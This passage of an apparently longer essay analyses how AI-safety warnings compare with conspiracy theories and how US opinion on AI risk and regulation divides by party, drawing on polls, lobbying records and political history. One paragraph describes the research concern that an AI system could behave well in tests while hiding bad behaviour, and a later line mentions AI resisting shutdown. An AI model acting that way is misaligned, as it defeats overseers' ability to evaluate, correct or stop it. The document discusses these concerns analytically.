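| Secrecy | Companies announce what they are building | The group hides its aim behind talk of security and safety |
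| What would count against it | Very capable systems that reliably accept correction, even when they could avoid it | Records or testimony showing that the supposed plotters act separately and for the reasons they give |

The clearest difference is intent. The disaster Kokotajlo describes could happen even if everyone at the company were honest and well-meaning, whereas the plot Dragu describes requires people with bad intentions.

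Some safety advocates accuse people of bad intentions. Futurism reported Yoshua Bengio's warning that members of an elite "fringe" in the technology industry want AI to replace humans. This is close to a conspiracy claim, but it doesn't depend on a secret plot, because some technologists say openly that they would welcome machine successors.

AI warnings are harder to distinguish from conspiracy theories when they involve secrecy. Some researchers fear that an AI system could behave well during tests because it has learned that bad behaviour leads to correction. Like a conspiracy theory, this claim involves a hidden plan, although the planner is the AI system. The claim is also more difficult to refute, because good behaviour may be a pretence. A researcher who treated every reassuring test as further evidence of deception would be reasoning like someone who takes a lack of documents as evidence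 of a cover-up. She can avoid this by saying in advance what would reassure her, such as good behaviour when the system has no sign that anyone is watching.

Dragu's claim could in principle be refuted too, and people have sometimes uncovered real conspiracies. But he explains the ridicule his organisation has met by saying that globalists controlled most of the news media. So a journalist who investigates and finds no plot becomes another suspect. *Conspiracy Theories as Culturally Evolved Epistemologies* proposes that such theories are best understood as shared systems for deciding what counts as knowledge. If so, a campaigner is unlikely to change the minds of Dragu's readers with one more fact, because they will interpret it by the same rules.

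### When companies warn about their own products

In 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all signed a statement that AI could cause human extinction, then kept building more powerful systems. This seems strange enough to need an explanation.

A safety researcher might say that AI companies keep building a technology they fear because of competition. Each company thinks that if it stopped alone, a less careful rival would get there first. A sceptic might say that the companies' warnings are advertising, because a product that could end the world must be very powerful. One of Dragu's readers might conclude that the companies are frightening the public into accepting a world government that they expect to run.

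The signatures fit all three explanations, so they don't show which one is right. The "Right to Warn" letter is more useful evidence. Bengio signed it, along with current and former employees of AI companies who claimed that the companies were silencing them about the technology's dangers. A company that saw every warning as good advertising would have little reason to silence its employees. However, it might like grand warnings about AI in general and still want to suppress an embarrassing one about its own carelessness. The letter therefore counts against the simplest version of the marketing explanation, but not against the idea that companies choose which dangers to talk about.

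### Marketing, regulatory capture and hidden money

Accusations against the AI safety movement combine documented facts with claims about motives or secret control. For example, the charge that talk of extinction is marketing starts from the fact that companies profit when people think their technology is powerful. Tech Policy Press' *The Myth of AGI* argues that definitions of AGI mostly suit the economic arrangements of those who want to build it. It mentions a leaked agreement in which Microsoft and OpenAI defined AGI as a system that could generate $100 billion in profit.

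AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* goes further, claiming that the people most vocal about existential risk have done as much as anyone to speed up the industry. There is good evidence that they helped. Sam Altman, OpenAI's head, wrote in 2023 that Eliezer Yudkowsky had done more than anyone to accelerate AGI, partly by getting people interested in it. But a warning can have the opposite of its intended effect. Yudkowsky now campaigns to stop the technology, which suggests that his warnings are not marketing. Geoffrey Hinton left a senior job at Google in 2023, saying he wanted to talk about AI's dangers without considering the effect on the company.

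Heaven (2025), in *How AGI became the most consequential conspiracy theory of our time*, called belief in AGI itself a conspiracy theory, arguing that a machine that can do everything is "a dream, unmoored from reality". But even a wildly optimistic forecast isn't a conspiracy theory unless it involves a supposed secret plot. Companies publish their ambitions, and people can see over time whether the companies achieve them.

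Regulatory capture happens when an industry shapes the rules meant to restrain it. Altman asked the US Senate in May 2023 for an agency to license the most powerful models, and large companies can afford licences more easily than small ones. In October 2025, David Sacks accused Anthropic of pursuing "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that startups were among the company's most important customers and that it had supported exempting companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue from California's AI safety law.

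The lobbying record only partly fits the capture theory. OpenAI asked for licensing in general, but it had also lobbied the European Union to keep its general-purpose models out of the strictest category of the AI Act. In 2024 it opposed a California bill that would have required safety tests for the largest models. This looks more like a company that wants mild rules than one that invented a danger to get strict ones. The theory also can't explain the warnings of university researchers who have no AI company to protect.

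The claim about a hidden funding network is the one populist audiences are most likely to have heard, because conservative critics used it against Humans First. Coefficient Giving, the foundation at the centre of that claim, has paid for a large share of AI safety work. Under its earlier name, Open Philanthropy, it also gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and its executive director joined OpenAI's board. The foundation announced that grant on its website and publishes most of its other grants, so much of the "hidden" network is public. The size of the loan to Humans First is an exception, and critics are right to ask about it.

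Funding can influence which questions researchers study and which groups survive. To show secret control, critics would need more, such as messages in which a funder told a group what to conclude, or evidence that a group lost its funding for disagreeing. The accusations against Humans First, whose chair denies taking Dustin Moskovitz's money, included no such evidence.

### What happens to safety claims in conspiracy media

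Dragu's article illustrates what can happen to a safety argument when a conspiracy magazine takes it up. His family left communist Romania, where his father suspects informers foiled his attempts to defect. Much of the article is about real surveillance, such as American intelligence agencies buying personal data and China tracking the Uyghurs. But he also presents vaccine passports and content moderation during the pandemic as parts of one globalist operation.

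Dragu thinks it is a grave mistake to focus on superintelligence, which may never exist, and ignore what governments can do with the AI they already have. But he quotes John Lennox, an Oxford mathematician and Christian writer, on a scenario from a book by Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute. As Lennox describes it, a system called Prometheus takes over the Earth and makes everyone wear a bracelet that can give a lethal injection. Tegmark offered this as one of about a dozen possible futures. Lennox considers it almost identical to the Book of Revelation's prophecy about the mark of the beast.

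Dragu then uses Peter Thiel's argument to reject the remedy. He expects the United Nations to propose international control "over our keyboards" and to say it is for our own good. Kokotajlo hopes countries will enforce AI agreements by verifying what computer hardware is doing, and Dragu's readers would probably see this as confirming the plot. They might still support limits on government surveillance, since Dragu urges them to rein in AI through civic engagement. But their fear would do little to help a campaigner who wants an international treaty.

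The closest thing to a systematic study of how conspiracy communities respond to AI warnings is *Conspiracies and Algorithms* (Li, 2026), which analyzed 10,087 discussion threads from these communities on Reddit. It found that they share many of the general public's concerns about algorithms, such as surveillance and the integrity of information. The threads were about algorithms in general, so they don't show how users treat the claim that AI could escape control.

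Nobody seems to have tracked particular safety claims through conspiracy podcasts, the apocalyptic Orthodox websites or the online rumours about data centers. Counting mentions of superintelligence would be misleading, because the count would include articles like Dragu's, which raise the idea mainly to dismiss it. Researchers also haven't tested whether a warning about loss of control makes people more likely to believe in a human plot, or whether it leads conspiracy believers to accept that a disaster could happen without a plot.

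## Whether AI danger is becoming a partisan issue

AI warnings may lose some listeners if people associate them with conspiracy theories, but could lose about half the country if people associate them with one political party. American polls show little polarization (growing distance between the parties' supporters) in how dangerous people think AI is, and more in what they want the government to do. The largest change is in trust in the government to regulate AI, on which Democrats and Republicans have switched positions since 2024.

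### How worried each party is

Pew's surveys show that Democrats and Republicans have converged in their concern about AI in daily life. In 2021, 31% of Democrats were more concerned than excited, and the share of Republicans was about 15 points higher, according to Tech Brew's *Republicans and Democrats agree on one thing* (2025). By 2023 the figures were 46% of Democrats and 59% of Republicans. In June 2025 they were 51% and 50%, according to *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (Anderson and Bishop, 2025). Each group includes independents who lean towards that party.

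Democrats and Republicans were about equally worried in 2025 because Democrats had become more worried and Republicans less so. Journalists took the result as a sign of consensus, but the parties would be level only briefly if those trends continued. Pew broke down its June 2026 figures by age but not by party, so evidence of the later trend has to come from other pollsters.

Polls from 2026 suggest that Democrats are now more worried about AI than Republicans, by a margin that depends on the question. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's summer survey, 41% of Democrats and 36% of Republicans expected AI to harm the country. That difference may be due to chance, which could produce a gap of seven points between groups of that size. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found a much wider gap in March, when 49% of Democrats and 28% of Republicans were "very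 concerned" about AI. Most people in both parties, 89% of Democrats and 78% of Republicans, were at least "somewhat concerned."

The pattern is similar for danger to humanity. In a December 2025 poll described in Cobb County Courier's *Poll finds bipartisan agreement on a key issue*, 60% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans thought AI would threaten humanity's future. In the 2023 Reuters/Ipsos poll, Trump's voters were more likely than Biden's to see such a threat. The two polls asked different questions, and one compared parties while the other compared the candidates' voters. Still, the change matches the one in Pew's data, and it weakens the idea that conservatives are the most ready to believe that AI endangers everyone.

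Democrats and Republicans were about equally likely to rate AI as highly risky for society (48.7% and 47.0%) in a University of Wisconsin survey of 2,519 adults in October 2025 (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026, *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence*). The parties did differ in whether they trusted scientists to keep the public's interests in mind. A scientist's warning about AI could therefore divide people by party even though both parties rate the risk similarly.

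However, people with little faith in science were at least as worried about AI as those with more. Eom and colleagues scored respondents on how far they accepted science as a source of knowledge and public guidance. Among low scorers, 53% saw high risks for society, compared with 48% of high scorers. The groups differed much more on benefits, which 18% of low scorers and 37% of high scorers rated as large. People who distrust scientists may dismiss their warnings about AI but fear it anyway, partly because they don't believe scientists' promises about it.

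### Remedies and the people who would apply them

The table compares answers to questions that pollsters have asked more than once. The figures on confidence come from Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP*.

| Answer | Dates | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited about AI | 2023 → 2025 | 46% → 51% | 59% → 50% |
| AI will harm the country | Spring → summer 2026 | 45% → 41% | 38% → 36% |
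| Government has done too little to regulate AI | Spring → summer 2026 | 77% → 80% | 53% → 58% |
| Oppose new data centers in their area | Spring → summer 2026 | 57% → 69% | 39% → 54% |
| Little or no confidence in government to regulate AI | 2024 → 2026 | 54% → 74% | 70% → 61% |
| Little or no confidence in companies to use AI responsibly | 2024 → 2026 | 59% → 65% | 60% → 53% |

Democrats are much keener on AI regulation, but most Republicans also want more of it. In May 2026, Politico's *Poll* reported that only 13% of Trump's 2024 voters wanted the federal government to stay out and let the market decide, while about three in four wanted either strict rules or broad principles for companies to work out. Halting AI development has also had some support on the right. *Artificial Intelligence in Election Campaigns* (2024) found that 41% agreed that work on powerful AI should stop immediately,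 in a sample of 1,477 people who on average rated Republicans far above Democrats.

The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) calls partisan differences negligible, but the institute campaigns for caution, and Annenberg's survey found a 22-point gap. The two organisations asked different questions. The institute had voters choose between policies, and they preferred mandatory safety standards. Annenberg asked respondents to judge the government's record, and loyal Trump voters may hesitate to say that his administration has done too little, even if they want the same standards as Democrats.

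Competition with China divides Republicans. Politico found that 54% of Trump voters who didn't identify with MAGA put safe, well-regulated AI first, even if China developed it faster. MAGA voters split evenly between safety and speed, at 42% each. Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, based on an April 2026 poll, also found that more Republicans supported regulation than opposed it, even if it might let China take the lead.

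The most detailed polling on preemption of state AI laws comes from the Institute for Family Studies, which campaigns against it. Its *Americans Oppose the AI Regulation Moratorium by a 3-to-1 Margin* reports a survey of 763 voters from 18 June 2025, two weeks before the Senate removed the moratorium. It found 55% against blocking state AI rules for ten years and 18% in favour. In November, the institute's *Poll* found 57% against putting a similar measure in a military spending bill and 19% in favour. Harris voters opposed it by 70% to 14%, and Trump voters by 43% to 25%. The institute described this as majorities across parties, although fewer than half of Trump voters were opposed.

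Neither question mentioned the supporters' complaint about fifty sets of state rules, so the opposition is probably less firm than the margins suggest. Nearly a third of Trump voters were unsure in November. Politico later found that 59% of Trump voters wanted the federal government to set AI rules, while 24% wanted the states to. A voter can prefer national rules and still object to Congress blocking state rules before national ones exist.

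Partisans trust the federal government more to regulate AI when their own party holds the White House. Pew found that doubt about the government fell by nine points among Republicans and rose by 20 among Democrats after Trump returned to office. Anderson and Bishop found that by March 2025 Democrats were more likely to trust the European Union to regulate AI (54%) than their own country (36%). Fox News reported in January 2026 that 57% of MAGA supporters had confidence in the federal government to regulate AI, compared with 36% of all voters. Amy Kremer's followers may therefore be less afraid of a federal testing office than Robert Maginnis expects, at least while Trump appoints its leaders.

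Republicans have also come to view AI companies more favorably. Axios (2026) reports that OpenAI's reputation score was one point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024 and 12 points higher two years later. Anthropic's scores differed by only one point between the parties, according to The Washington Times (2026), which also notes that Trump had ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's products. His order may have kept Anthropic from gaining the Republican goodwill that other AI firms did. The poll hadn't included Anthropic before, so there are no earlier scores for comparison.

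### How an issue comes to belong to a party

Most voters don't have time to study AI policy, so when party leaders take opposite sides, their supporters learn from them which side to take. Political scientists call such a signal from a trusted leader an elite cue. After enough repetition, the position becomes part of a person's identity, and changing their mind may mean arguing with friends and family.

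In *How New Issues Become Polarized*, Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff looked for early signs of partisan division over AI among state legislators. Around the start of 2022, they surveyed 129 legislative offices in 44 states, only about 2% of those they contacted. They also followed AI bills in Idaho, Colorado and Illinois. They found that support was broad in both parties, even for regulation, because neither party had a settled position and legislators listened to academics.

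Jacobson and colleagues name four things that can end agreement between the parties: how people define the problem, which remedy they propose, who speaks for it, and which existing policy area it is placed in. They think agreement has become harder as AI has moved into areas where the parties already disagree, lobbyists have become better organised, and legislators have moved from soft measures to stronger ones. Nearly the same chatbot bill might pass with votes from both parties if presented as child protection and fail if presented as a measure against racial bias.

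Fights over data centers may be the most likely way for concern about losing control of AI to get drawn into the old partisan dispute over the environment. Annenberg found that 58% of Democrats but only 37% of Republicans expected AI to harm the environment. AP-NORC found in September 2026 that the parties put similar weight on keeping AI under human control but differed on environmental harm and competition with other countries. A campaigner who talks mainly about water and emissions could lead Republicans to see AI safety as one more environmental cause, though opposition to local data centers grew in both parties in 2026.

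### The climate precedent

American opinion on climate change split along party lines within about a decade. In 1997, Gallup found that roughly half of each party's supporters thought the effects of global warming had already begun. By 2008, about three-quarters of Democrats thought so, but only about four in ten Republicans. During those years, Al Gore, a Democratic vice president, helped negotiate the Kyoto climate treaty, and President George W. Bush rejected it. Gore became the best-known voice on the subject with his 2006 film.

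Shows of bipartisan unity did not prevent the parties from splitting over climate change. In July 1997 the Senate voted 95–0 for a resolution against any climate treaty that exempted developing countries or seriously harmed the American economy. In 2008 Newt Gingrich, a former Republican speaker of the House, sat beside the Democratic speaker, Nancy Pelosi, in an advertisement that called for action on climate change. Three years later, while seeking the Republican nomination for president, he called the appearance the dumbest thing he had done in years. The unity shown in the 99–1 vote against the AI moratorium and in the joint appearances of Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon could break down too.

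Some campaigners would accept AI danger becoming a partisan issue, because a party with a majority can pass strong laws by itself. Democrats did this in 2022 with the largest climate law in American history, but Republicans cut back much of it in 2025. Developers of dangerous AI would need to obey safety rules under every president, so a law that lasted three years would be of limited use.

AI still differs from climate change in ways that may slow a partisan split. Republicans began as the more worried party, and both parties are divided internally. Ron DeSantis, Florida's governor, opposed Trump's efforts to override state AI laws, and Utah Republicans clashed with the White House over a safety bill. Byron Donalds, a Republican congressman from Florida, told NOTUS that he didn't support a blanket federal moratorium. Fox News' *MAGA begins to crack as 2026 GOP roster backs away* (2026) described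 Republican midterm candidates distancing themselves from Trump on data centers. In 2024, California's Democratic governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed an AI safety bill that his own party's legislators had passed.

Voters seem to have noticed that neither party has a clear position. Ortutay and Sanders report that only about half of Republicans and half of Democrats thought their own party was better equipped to handle AI, and roughly three in ten of each said neither party was.

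The Annenberg Public Policy Center's spring survey asked whether Kamala Harris would have done a better job than Trump in eight policy areas. AI regulation was the least polarized, but 73% of Democrats and 8% of Republicans still said she would have done better. That 65-point gap is large, though smaller than the gaps of about 75 points on immigration and the economy. Democrats and Republicans were only seven points apart when asked about AI's impact without a politician being named. Comparing two rivals invites a partisan answer, so the Harris question exaggerates the effect of naming politicians, but it gives some idea of how partisan AI could become once voters think of it as a contest between leaders.

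### Experiments on party cues

No published experiment seems to have tested whether attaching a named leader to an AI safety policy changes people's opinion of it. The nearest one is about taxes. Particle's *New Poll Shows Trump Endorsement Drives Supporters to Accept Higher Taxes* reports that Politico and the pollster Public First found in December 2025 that the median Trump supporter would accept about $65 more a month in taxes for a bill he endorsed. On some measures, his endorsement had more than twice the effect of one from other Republican lawmakers. If Trump's supporters will accept higher taxes for a bill he endorses, they may follow him even more readily on AI testing, which would have no noticeable cost for most of them.

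Earlier research cited in *Polarizing Political Polls* (2023) suggests that party cues work best on issues that haven't yet become political. Many voters still don't see AI as a political issue. *What do people expect from Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) found that supporters of the Democrats in the United States and the Greens in Germany favored all four kinds of AI moderation it covered more than others did, in line with their leaders' statements. This is consistent with supporters following cues, but they and their leaders may simply share the same values.

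Messengers can also become less persuasive when people see them as partisan. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had 2,144 Americans discuss a mistaken belief about economic policy with ChatGPT. When participants were told in a short message that the chatbot was biased against their party, the chatbot persuaded them 28% less, and they argued back more. An AI scientist seen as a Democrat might similarly become less persuasive to Republicans, although people may judge a human expert differently from a chatbot.

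Other results give some hope to cross-party campaigners. In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026), people talked about politics with an AI that broke the expected link between party and opinion. They became less hostile to the other side and saw the parties as closer together, but didn't change their own views on the issue. This suggests that a MAGA activist who calls for AI testing may weaken the idea that regulation is a Democratic cause without persuading many Republicans to support regulation.

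### After the September resignations

In July 2026, YouGov found that 68% of Democrats and 56% of Republicans thought AI was advancing too quickly. At the end of September, after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and Trump rejected a slowdown, AP-NORC found 76% and 54%. The gap seems to have grown from 12 points to 22.

Most of that growth is on the Democratic side. This may mean that Democrats responded to the warnings, or to Trump's opposition, while Republicans hardly moved, but the pollsters may simply have sorted independents differently. The national figures were almost the same in the two polls, 63% and 64%, and they should have risen if Democrats had become so much more worried, unless independents had grown calmer. No comparable party figures seem to have appeared since the November midterms, so the effect of the campaigns is unknown.

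### Two forecasts

One forecast is that an alliance across the parties will keep AI safety from becoming partisan, as climate policy did. Voters who hear Bannon and Sanders, or a pastor and a union leader, ask for similar controls would have no simple party line to follow. If this is right, most Republicans should keep supporting regulation even when Trump argues against it, and many voters should keep saying that neither party handles AI better.

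A rival forecast is that a clear signal from the president could split voters along party lines within months. Sanders and Schneier (2026) argued in *As the US Midterms Approach, AI Is Going to Emerge* that Trump's December 2025 order against state AI laws had already clarified where the factions stood, though few other leaders had taken a strong stand. If the forecast is right, Republican support for regulation should fall soon after he gives such a signal, first among MAGA supporters, while Democratic support should rise and fewer voters should be unsure.

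Events so far support the first forecast about remedies. Trump backed preemption on 18 November 2025, according to the Institute for Family Studies' *Trump Backs Moratorium on State AI Regulation* (2025), and signed the order a few weeks later. Yet the share of Republicans who said the government had done too little was slightly higher in summer 2026 than in spring. Republican opposition to local data centers rose by 15 points over the same months, although Trump promoted them.

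Trump has sent mixed signals, so the second forecast remains partly untested. In June 2026 his administration set up a system for examining new models and forced Anthropic to withdraw two of them. A Republican who wants AI testing can still think Trump agrees with her. People also know first-hand about a data center that may raise their electricity bill, while hardly anyone has experienced an AI system that resists shutdown. A cue from Trump is therefore more likely to change minds about superintelligence than about data centers or children's chatbots, where cross-party alliances already have a firmer base.

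The next change of president could matter as much as anything Trump says. If a Democrat took office in 2029 and proposed the federal testing that Humans First has asked for, Pew's figures suggest that many Republicans would lose confidence in the regulator again. Kremer would then have to defend the regulator she campaigned for to an audience that no longer trusted the people running it.
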